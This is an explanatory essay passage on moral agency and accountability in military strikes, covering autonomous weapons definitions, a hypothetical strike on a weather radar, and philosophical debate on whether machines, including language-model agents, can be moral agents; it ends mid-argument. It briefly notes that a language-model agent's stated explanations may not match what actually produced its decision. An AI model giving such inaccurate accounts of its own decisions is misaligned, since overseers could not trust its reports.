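# Moral agency and moral accountability in military operations, and whether a machine can meet either requirement

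## What the two requirements are, and where machines enter a military strike

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, respond to them and act for them. People are morally accountable for what they did or allowed when others can justifiably demand an explanation from them, blame them, punish them or make them repair the harm. Armed forces expect moral agency of anyone who uses lethal force, and they expect somebody to be accountable when force goes wrong. Both expectations took shape when people made nearly every decision to fire. Some weapons now select their own targets, and some software proposes targets for a human to attack. This raises the questions of whether a machine could meet either expectation, and whether the people around it can still meet them when the machine has chosen the target.

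To act for a reason is to do something because of that reason. A driver who brakes because a child has stepped into the road acts for a reason, but if her engine had happened to die at the same spot, the car would have stopped only by luck. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons in a range of situations, and to act differently when those reasons change, reasons-responsiveness. The driver has this capacity if she would also have braked for a fallen cyclist and would have driven on if the road had been empty.

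### How agency and accountability come apart

A three-year-old finds a loaded pistol in a drawer and shoots her brother. She caused the wound and may even have meant to pull the trigger, but she cannot yet understand why it was a terrible thing to do, so nobody could reasonably blame her. The adult who left the pistol there has to answer for the shooting.

A captain at a headquarters receives a message that refugees have moved onto a road, puts it in his pocket and forgets it. An hour later an artillery battery shells the road. The captain has full moral agency but failed to use it. Although he fired nothing himself, he is accountable because passing on the message was his job and he could have done it.

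Suppose a landmine kills a farmer ten years after a war. The mine has no agency, and it would be absurd to demand that it answer for the death. Whoever laid it without keeping a map may be accountable, and so may the state that never cleared the field. But if a careful engineer laid it inside a marked fence and a flood carried it away, perhaps nobody is accountable for the death.

Agency, then, is a standing capacity, while accountability is for a particular act or omission. The cases of the child and the mine also show that when whatever did the harm lacks agency, someone else may or may not be accountable for it. The same is true of a machine that is not a moral agent. A responsibility gap arises when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. Whether such a machine leaves a gap depends on the people behind it.

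People use "responsible" to describe several different relations, and the shelled road helps to separate them. The gun crew caused the deaths. They are answerable for firing because it makes sense to ask them why they did it, and they have a good answer, since headquarters had told them the road was clear. The blame falls on the captain rather than the crew. Legal liability is separate and depends on statutes and treaties. A court may find that the captain committed no crime by forgetting a message, and the state may owe the families compensation whatever the court decides. The duty to prevent the next such death falls on whoever can now change how the headquarters handles messages, including an officer who arrived a week after the shelling and did nothing wrong.

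Philosophers divide moral responsibility further. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three conceptions of it. An act or attitude is attributable to a person when it reflects on who that person is, and so supports a judgement of character such as "careless" or "loyal". A person is answerable for an act or attitude when it makes sense to ask them to justify it, which requires that it expressed some judgement about what counted in its favour. Accountability exposes a wrongdoer to blame and sanction, and requires more capacities than answerability does. Shoemaker gives the example of a serial killer's mother who cannot stop caring for her son although she judges him worthless. He holds that her love is attributable to her but that she is not answerable for it.

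Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On Smith's account, the mother's love does rest on reasons, namely the history she shares with her son. A woman who gave the baby up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel that love. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to another person. She concedes that she sees no way to settle the disagreement over examples like the mother. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, also doubts that the three forms of responsibility are distinct, arguing that Shoemaker gives too little support for the different competences he attaches to them.

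The dispute matters more for machines than for captains, who normally qualify on any of these views. If Shoemaker is right, something might meet a less demanding standard and still fail the one for accountability. On Smith's view, there is a single test, which is whether a demand for justification makes sense. She illustrates it with the question "Why are you so short?", which can only be a request for an explanation because nobody's height expresses a judgement. An investigator who asks why a missile turned towards a school may also be asking only for an explanation. Moral accountability, as defined at the outset, is broader than Shoemaker's term because it covers both the demand for an answer and the blame or sanction that may follow a bad one.

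### Why armed forces ask for both

In *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, a study centred on Italian military law, Sergio (2026) counts the superior's power to give orders and the subordinate's duty to obey them among the rules that make armed forces efficient. The duty has an exception for what Sergio calls the manifestly criminal order. The standard example is an order to shoot prisoners.

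*Command responsibility* (2002), a training lesson for officers by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that soldiers have a duty not to carry out a plainly unlawful order. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order is guilty of a war crime if he knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. The Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals after the Second World War allowed superior orders to reduce a sentence but not to excuse the crime. The duty to refuse presupposes moral agency, or something close to it, because the soldier has to see what is wrong with an order while the people around him are carrying it out, and then act on what he sees.

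The lesson also gives a less dramatic example than refusal. A unit attacking a town comes upon a clearly marked hospital that its intelligence had missed, and the artillery is about to shell the site on a timed fire plan. The commander had no reason to think the plan unlawful when he approved it, but in the lesson, a good commander cancels the fire mission by radio. The hospital survives because someone notices that the reasons for and against firing have changed and can still stop the guns.

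According to the same lesson, commanders are also criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were about to commit a war crime and did nothing to prevent it, or if they fail to punish or report a crime already committed. Lawyers call this command responsibility. Staff officers, who command nobody, are liable too if they learn of a crime and neither prevent nor report it. A commander who has given the orders remains responsible for subordinates' conduct throughout the engagement.

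A force could have moral agency without accountability, or accountability without moral agency. Conscientious soldiers might serve under generals whom no court can reach, or a strict court might have authority over soldiers who shoot at whatever their officers point to. Armies want both because agency can stop a wrongful attack before it happens, while accountability gives commanders a reason to train and supervise and gives victims someone to bring their complaints to.

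### The stages of a strike

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply throughout. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm.

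A planned strike begins with the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation should achieve and within what limits. According to the ICRC lesson, the legal question at this stage is whether the mission itself is lawful, and an officer in doubt should ask up the chain of command. Software has begun to enter this stage too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Scale AI's plan for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would propose courses of action to commanders.

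In the next stage, target nomination, analysts propose particular objects or people to attack and assemble the intelligence on each. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human who decides whether to attack, are used heavily at this stage. *Moral Machines on the Battlefield* (Carroll, 2026), an essay on an Australian Defence website, describes systems that analyse satellite images and give risk assessments or targeting suggestions for a person to review.

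A military lawyer then advises whether the proposed target and weapon comply with the three rules and with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when its members may fire. The lawyer works largely from the file that the analysts and their software have produced, and so may miss an error in it. Only a commander with authority for that kind of target can approve the strike. The proportionality judgement relies on estimates of blast damage and of the number of civilians nearby, which may also come from software.

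Engagement is the attack itself. Aircrew, gunners or drone operators carry it out, and they may be the last people able to call it off. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. But according to Just Security, each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, pick out and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate by itself.

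Damage assessment is the last stage. Staff compare images and signals from before and after the strike, decide whether to strike again, and try to establish whether civilians died. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon. In an urgent strike, all the stages may take only minutes, and one officer may perform several of them.

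### Kinds of weapon, and the loop

A remotely piloted drone separates the pilot from the target, but it can leave every decision about whom to attack to the pilot. A decision-support system also leaves the decision to a human, but that person may have looked only for targets the software suggested. Carroll worries that people using such systems will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, especially under time pressure.

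The United States defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the 2023 directive quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The person who activates one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in a report on the arms-control talks in Geneva. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A landmine also goes off without further intervention, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) expressly excludes mines.

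The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred in practice. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group. Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether a human has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts for the tanks one by one.

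Debates outside the Pentagon more often speak of a decision loop:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation, or nobody can intervene in time.

These labels describe how a weapon is used as much as how it is designed. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can perform a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

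The American directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Many people mistakenly believe that it demands a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the directive, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was still correcting the belief two years after the revision.

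### The radar case

The radar case is hypothetical but plausible, because Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radars since the early 1990s.

An air commander has transport aircraft due to cross the front at dawn. Intelligence reports that an enemy air-defence battery has moved into a valley, but nobody knows where its radars are. The commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching a 10 km by 10 km area for air-defence radars. The munition is a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack. After seventy minutes it picks up a signal, classifies the source as an air-defence radar and dives. The source is a civilian weather radar, and the strike kills six technicians working on it.

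| Person | Decided | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To train the classifier on recordings of military radars | It had misidentified 2 of 100 sources in tests | How it would classify this model of weather radar |
| Procurement official | To clear the munition for use against air-defence radars | The tests included no weather radars; the official noted this in an annex to the manual | Where commanders would use it |
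| Intelligence analyst | To nominate the valley as the search area | The list of protected sites was nine days old | The weather service had set up the radar four days earlier |
| Legal adviser | To advise that the mission was lawful | The list showed no civilian radar in the valley | The age of the list, and the contents of the annex |
| Commander | To order the mission and set its limits | The test error rate, and that no person would confirm the target | That the weather radar and the technicians were there, and what the annex contained |
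| Operator | To enter the limits and launch | Nobody could watch or recall the munition after launch | What it would attack, and when |

The munition compared a signal with stored patterns and carried no sensor that could detect people on the ground. When the signal stopped, the staff recorded that an air-defence radar had been destroyed. The record was corrected two days later on the basis of photographs.

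The weapon is autonomous under the American definition because the people involved chose a class of target and an area, but not a particular radar. They were out of the loop because they had no means of watching or recalling the weapon. The 2023 directive requires such weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and this attack did. ICRC (2026) proposes stricter rules for a future treaty, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. An air-defence radar is military by nature, so the commander's order would have satisfied these two proposals too.

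## Philosophical analysis: what a moral agent must be able to do, and whether a machine could do it

The munition in the radar case dived on a weather radar while six people were working on it. A pilot might have seen a civilian truck and unarmed technicians, and turned away. To turn away for a moral reason, she would need three abilities: to appreciate that the technicians' presence counts against attacking, to change course in response, and to do so for their sake rather than because, say, she was low on fuel. The munition had none of these abilities. Philosophers disagree about whether a more capable machine could have them, and much of the dispute is about whether it would have to be conscious.

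### Appreciating a moral reason

A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against an act. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes noticing a morally relevant fact from treating it as a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where nobody would get hurt. He might notice that the injury is morally relevant and still not count it against taking the short path. Conversely, someone who has trouble reading faces may know that causing pain is a reason to stop but fail to see that anyone is in pain.

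A machine can detect people without any appreciation of why their presence matters. For example, a program that draws a box around every human figure in a video works identically whether a drone uses the boxes to avoid people or to steer into them.

Appreciation also requires moral concepts. Semler suggests that an agent must at least be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. For example, a recruit learns to salute officers and not to shoot prisoners. She can tell the two kinds of norm apart if she sees that the army could abolish saluting but could not make it right to shoot prisoners by changing the manual.

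Someone might weigh moral reasons correctly with the help of a rulebook and still not understand them. Semler describes understanding with a list of abilities borrowed from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from it, and do the same for a similar case. A soldier lacks this last ability if he spares hospitals with a red cross on the roof but shells a school full of wounded people because no rule mentions schools.

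### Responding to it

Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, argues against the common assumption that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. On his account, responsibility requires only "guidance control", which means guiding one's behaviour in the way that free agents do, and not "regulative control", which means having genuine alternatives. Suppose a gunner decides to shell a village and shells it. Unknown to her, another officer has wired the gun to fire at that moment whatever she does. The village would have been shelled anyway, but the gunner still guided the shot and deserves the blame for it.

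Véliz (2021) writes in *Moral zombies* that one reason nobody feels moral outrage at algorithms is that they could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. If Fischer is right, this inability does not by itself disqualify algorithms as moral agents.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a book chapter first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) start from the idea that a person has guidance control when an action comes from her own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead her to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.

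This standard is too easy to meet. Imagine a gunner who would hold fire if his target stood on one leg, and for no other reason whatever. He is weakly responsive, but he has no real grasp of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore moved to moderate reasons-responsiveness, which has two parts:

- Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. It must be regular, in a pattern that other people can make sense of, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. A gunner who sees that two children are a reason to hold fire should see that ten children are a stronger one.
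- Reactivity is the ability to change what one does because of the reasons one recognises. It need only be weak, so a single possible case is enough.

The requirements are unequal so that weak-willed people remain responsible. For example, a soldier might know that he should not loot, but stop only if a military policeman stood beside him. Because he can react to that reason, he has no excuse for ignoring the others. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he misses his daughter's wedding next door. The man would leave the house if it caught fire, so he is weakly reactive, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. If Mele is right, a machine could also pass the reactivity test too easily.

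The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by coming to see herself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target for praise and blame. This requirement excludes someone whose desires a brain surgeon implanted yesterday, but being shaped by others is not enough to exclude someone, since nobody chooses her own upbringing.

R. Jay Wallace instead bases moral responsibility on fairness. According to *Review Of "Responsibility And The Moral Sentiments" By R. J. Wallace* (1995), he argues that holding people responsible involves resentment, indignation and guilt, and that these emotions are justified only when they are fair. They are fair towards anyone who has the powers to grasp moral reasons and to control her conduct accordingly. Wallace calls these the powers of reflective self-control, and a commander who fails to use them on a particular occasion still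 has them.

Wallace expects people who blame someone to feel emotion, but does not list emotion among the powers the blamed person must have. A machine without feelings might therefore qualify. One objection is that moral self-control depends on being able to hold oneself and others responsible, which involves feeling guilt and resentment. On this view, an agent without those feelings would have the two powers only to a limited degree at best.

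Philip Pettit holds that a company or other organised group is a fit target for blame if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge which option is better, and can act on that judgement. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) adapts these conditions to AI. The system must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information those judgements need or reasonable access to it, and control which option it takes. A well-organised company may qualify because it has ethics committees and compliance departments whose findings change what it does. Outsiders can also challenge its conduct with moral reasons and get reasons back, which they cannot do with a dog. Pettit calls an agent that can take part in such exchanges "conversable".

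List sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent a system from meeting the conditions, though he judged in 2021 that existing systems did not meet them. One weakness in his analogy between companies and machines is that companies are made up of conscious people and may respond to moral reasons only because some of those people do. He answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds, however its members bring this about. That may be enough to show that companies can be moral agents, but it cannot show that something with no conscious parts would respond in the same way.

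List also argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, including military ones, only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

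### Acting for it

A mercenary who spares prisoners to ransom them does what a decent soldier would do, but for a different reason. Véliz follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that someone deserves praise for a right act only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Watching what the mercenary and the decent soldier do on one occasion is not enough to tell them apart. On the standard theory of action, they differ in the beliefs, desires and intentions that caused the act.

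List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. Many animals and some robots meet this definition without being moral agents. Semler thinks that a robot would act for a moral reason if, for example, it believed that helping a stranger is right, desired to do what is right, and helped the stranger as a result.

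She argues that none of the best-known theories of belief requires a belief to feel like anything. In her example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and she need not feel anything in believing it. Wanting something often does come with a feeling, but a teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard and feel nothing in particular.

Philosophers also dispute whether a machine's goals are its own. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems lack intentions of their own, because their purposes come from the people who design and use them. Similarly, a road sign means "stop" only because drivers and officials treat it that way. If every state inside a machine gets its meaning from people in this way, the machine never acts for a reason, however well its behaviour fits one.

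### Whether a moral agent has to feel

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as being in pain or seeing a square. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which a system has if information is available to it for memory and reasoning, whether or not it feels anything. Semler considers access consciousness plainly necessary for moral agency but denies that phenomenal consciousness is. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) set out to establish what conditions something must meet to be accountable for its behaviour, and then whether those conditions presuppose consciousness. Semler lists him among the sceptics on the ground that he thinks deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

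Véliz argues that moral agency requires feeling. She imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. If it stepped on a woman's foot and moved away when told that this hurt, Véliz doubts that it would be responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She is more dismissive of actual algorithms, which resemble people only in some of their functions. In her view, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist by considering the consequences of its killing. Its "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached. She concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.

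Her argument depends on two claims. The first is that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. One need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by drawing on other pains. The second, in which she follows David Hume, is that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without the help of feeling.

Semler answers that personal experience contributes less to understanding than it seems to. Having been sad does not teach anyone what depression is like. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. Many people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what it is like to be one. She describes a zombie that has injured someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no reason why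 its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

She admits that her examples leave a gap. The people in them are conscious, and may understand refugees and octopuses only because they have felt something themselves. Nothing known to exist has moral understanding without consciousness. So she claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

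Hume's view of motivation does not settle the matter in Véliz's favor either, because it leaves open what a desire is. If desires are feelings, an unfeeling machine has none. But Semler points out that a popular modern version of Hume's view defines a desire as whatever state combines with belief to produce action. A machine could have such a state. One can therefore agree with Hume that belief alone does not motivate and still think that an unfeeling machine could act for moral reasons.

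Theories of responsibility rarely mention feeling, but this is weak evidence that responsibility doesn't require it. Véliz suggests that philosophers took feeling for granted because, until recently, only humans made decisions that could wrong other people. In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) observes that most defenders of responsibility without consciousness give much the same argument, and finds it insufficient as it stands. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, even Semler argues that some decisions should stay with humans if unfeeling moral agents ever exist, because such machines would differ from people in moral status and in what they could feel.

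### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths seem to offer a test of whether moral agency requires empathy, since they can reason about other people's minds but are little moved by their suffering. The debate, which Semler reviews, began with a comparison between psychopaths and autistic people. Jeanette Kennett took autistic people to lack empathy but noted that they still deliberate and make moral judgements, and she concluded that moral agency does not require empathy. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On her account, psychopaths have a great deal of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Since psychopaths are the ones who go wrong morally, she concluded that moral agency requires affective empathy.

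Semler gives two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, because they understand that an act is wrong and either don't care enough or choose to do it anyway. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be the wide range of defects that Paul Litton has described in their rational self-governance.

Under Fischer and Ravizza's standard, a psychopath's responsibility depends partly on whether he recognises moral reasons. A psychopath who sees that a victim's pain is a reason to stop, but would stop only at the prospect of arrest, is receptive to a moral reason and weakly reactive to reasons in general, so he can be responsible for continuing. If he has learned only that other people call certain acts "wrong", and recognises no moral reason against those acts, he lacks the receptivity to moral reasons that the standard requires.

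But a psychopath still feels pain and pleasure, so he has the firsthand knowledge of pain that Véliz requires. His case is relevant to whether a moral agent must share other people's feelings, but it doesn't settle whether the agent must have any feelings at all. A language model that accurately describes a widow's grief may resemble him in not sharing that grief. But he also wants things for himself and can suffer if he does not get them. No human case can show what moral reasoning would be like in a being that feels nothing.

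### Criteria that avoid the question of consciousness

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a moral agent does not need a mind. In their view, a system is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil and is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without a direct stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. They call such an agent accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states.

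Véliz objects that independence from human help is beside the point, because tornadoes have it too. She argues that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fitting target for praise or blame. Tornadoes do not meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but her point holds for software that does. A program could learn from its surroundings, act unprompted and do great damage without recognising any moral reason. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense also gives nobody grounds to demand a justification from the program. Their criteria could still be useful for deciding which systems to monitor, modify or switch off.

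Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggested in 2020 that philosophers should stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents and ask instead how far artificial systems should take part in practices where people normally expect a moral agent. They found the debate about machine agency confused and of little practical use. Véliz objects that people ask about agency for practical reasons, because if an AI is not a moral agent, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does.

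Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, similarly treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and need not confer all at once. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. They suggest that a court might similarly seize the money of an AI agent with no identifiable owner.

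Such a rule might get victims paid, but it would not help a commander with the practical question of whether a machine can recognise a reason to call off an attack. Behdadi and Munthe may be right that the word "agent" causes confusion, but the abilities it refers to still matter to anyone deciding what to let a machine do.

### Arguments about language models

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Usually it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent built on such a model also has tools, so the text it produces can start a search, send a message or launch a weapon.

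Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Agents built on language models, however, often change course when someone types in an objection. Véliz could reply that the objection is just another instruction, and her claim about feeling would be unaffected. But it is now harder to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is responding to a reason or following an instruction.

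*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that such systems already qualify in part. On this view, weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for humans and machines alike, and current language models arguably show some of it. A model has to track what its users want in order to deal with them, and a system that can respond to someone else's reasons might also respond to its own.

This is a low standard. Under Fischer and Ravizza's original definition, even a gunner who would hold fire only for a man on one leg is weakly responsive to reasons, so a moral agent also needs regular receptivity. A model's ability to follow a user's reasons also does not show that it has reasons of its own. A good interrogator follows a prisoner's reasons closely without adopting them, but the interrogator already has his own aims, which a model may lack.

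Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not moral agents, because responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and commitments that the agent owns. In his view, a model's apparent intentionality is derived, its outputs commit it to nothing, and picking among them at random is not choosing. He is right about randomness, since a drone that tosses a coin before attacking has no more agency than one that always attacks. But those who defend a model's moral agency need not appeal to randomness, because reasons-responsiveness depends on whether different reasons would have led to a different act.

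Keshet also argues that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully describes how a model works. But a complete account of the cells in a human brain might not mention choosing either, and people still choose. The description alone therefore can't establish whether a model chooses. His argument depends largely on his further claim that full intentionality is intrinsic and that models have only derived intentionality.

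His point about commitment has some support in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes how models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A barrister also argues whichever side she is paid to argue, but she has opinions of her own. If a model has none, it is hard to say what it is committed to. The paper concludes that current models lack moral competence if that means evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It treats their ability to handle morally relevant information as a separate question.

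*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that to make a commitment is to hold a position among people who can challenge what one says and impose sanctions if it proves wrong, so it is a mistake to look inside the machine at all. An officer who reports that a road is clear risks her standing, but when a model produces the same sentence, only the people who rely on it risk anything. Fenoglio holds that no behavioural evidence could change this, however capable the model, although he leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

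His argument is more convincing about accountability than about agency. A castaway who holds no position in any practice, and whom nobody will ever question, can still recognise a moral reason not to take the last water from a sick companion.

### Three machines over the valley

Suppose any one of three machines could have searched the valley in the radar case. A seeker with fixed rules dives on any transmitter whose frequency and pulse rate fall within limits an engineer has set. An image classifier, trained on thousands of labelled photographs, steers a drone towards anything it scores above 0.9 as an air-defence radar. An agent built on a language model reads intelligence reports, consults a list of protected sites, and can launch an attack or call one off.

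Now suppose a message arrives that six civilian technicians are working on the radar. The seeker cannot process this information. Its engineer may have chosen narrow limits to spare civilians, but the seeker itself does not act for that reason.

The classifier cannot read the message either. Its developers could train it to detect people and add a rule that stops the attack when it finds any, but the drone would then spare the crew of a real air-defence radar as well as the technicians. A further rule about uniforms would fail if a civilian wore an old army jacket. Véliz gives the similar example of a programmer who forbids a machine to make people cry and then has to add an exception for vaccinating children. List agrees that no set of instructions could cover every case. He infers that machines in high-stakes settings need moral judgement, but Véliz doubts that they could ever have it.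 The classifier has none, because its scores measure only how closely an image resembles its training photographs.

The agent built on a language model can read the message, call off the attack and give the technicians as its reason. Whether it is regularly receptive depends on what it would do if there were one technician or twenty, if they were soldiers, or if the message were worded differently. Only experiments can settle that. The agent's printed explanation is weak evidence because it may not match what produced the decision. Fenoglio cites research in which models had some ability to report on their own internal states, but that ability was highly unreliable.

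It is also unclear whether the agent's way of deciding is its own. Its developer can retrain it overnight, and an operator can rewrite its instructions in a minute. Véliz grants that genes and culture also programme people in some ways. But a woman with a religious education may change the course of her life because she feels dissatisfied, and Véliz thinks machines lack the feeling that makes this possible. Even if a model writes "I am responsible for this", that does not establish that it sees itself as the source of what it does.

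If the message had never arrived, moral agency would not have saved the technicians. Even the most conscientious agent would probably have attacked as well, because it would have had only the staff's outdated list of protected sites and a radio receiver to go on. It would have lacked knowledge, which List treats as a separate condition from moral agency.

Some of these failures are inherent to a type of machine. A seeker with fixed limits will never have moral concepts, and neither will a classifier that only scores images, however accurate it becomes. The agent built on a language model may lack a stable standpoint, regular receptivity to reasons and reliable knowledge of its own workings, but engineers might one day remedy all three.

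None of the arguments shows that every possible machine must lack moral agency. Véliz comes closest, but her argument rules out only machines that do not feel. She accepts that caution may be warranted if machines become very similar to people, though she suspects they would need similar, perhaps biological, bodies. Keshet writes about language models, and Fenoglio about where machines stand in human practices. To exclude all machines, one would have to show both that moral agency requires some property, such as feeling, and that nothing manufactured could have it.

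The table below gives the position for the three machines as described. Wallace's two powers correspond to its second and third rows.

| Condition | Seeker with fixed rules | Trained image classifier | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects morally relevant facts | Fails: it measures only radio signals | Meets in part: it can detect people if someone trains it to | Meets in part: it can read that people are present, if a report mentions them |
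| Recognises moral reasons in a regular pattern | Fails: it has no moral concepts | Fails: a score does not count for or against attacking | Undecided: it can cite moral reasons, but may not do so consistently |
| Changes what it does because of those reasons | Fails: only the signal affects it | Fails: only the image affects it | Undecided: it may call off an attack, but the cause is hard to establish |
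| Decides by a mechanism that is its own | Fails: it has no view of itself | Fails: it has no view of itself | Undecided: it can claim responsibility without seeing itself as the source |
| Has the information it needs for a moral judgement | Fails: nobody can tell it about the technicians | Fails: an image shows too little | Meets if its reports are current |
| Controls which option it takes | Fails: it has no options to weigh | Fails: a threshold settles the matter | Undecided: it can launch or abort, but it is disputed whether it chooses |
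| Is interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Fails: its rules never change | Undecided: it learned in training but does not learn in flight | Undecided: it can use new information, but its rules may stay the same |
| Has intentions of its own | Fails: its purpose is the engineer's | Fails: its purpose is the developer's | Undecided: it is disputed whether goals that come from training and instructions can become its own |
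| Feels | Fails: there is no reason to think that it feels | Fails: there is no reason to think that it feels | Undecided: there is no good evidence of feeling and no agreed test for it |
| Holds a position among those who give and demand reasons | Fails: nobody can question it | Fails: nobody can question it | Fails at present: people can question it, but only people bear the consequences |

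## Philosophical argument: must whoever kills in war act for moral reasons?

Suppose an armed drone patrols a front line and attacks enemy soldiers without human approval. It is not a moral agent, but it makes no mistakes and never attacks civilians, the wounded or anyone who surrenders. It shoots a sentry at his post. A rifleman could lawfully have shot the same man. If the drone's attack was wrong and the rifleman's would not have been, the victim's identity cannot explain the difference.

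No existing weapon is this reliable. Many critics doubt that autonomous weapons could ever tell lawful targets from protected people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that these critics misunderstand the principle and define such weapons too broadly. Imagining a flawless drone sets that dispute aside and isolates the objections that better engineering could not remove. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call such objections deontological. They would count against autonomous weapons even if the weapons achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties on every side.

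Most of these objections come from just war theory, which concerns when people may go to war and how they may fight. According to *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a basic principle behind the debate is that those who fight should be moral agents. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave two arguments that machines cannot satisfy this principle.

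### Whether rules can replace judgement

Their first argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
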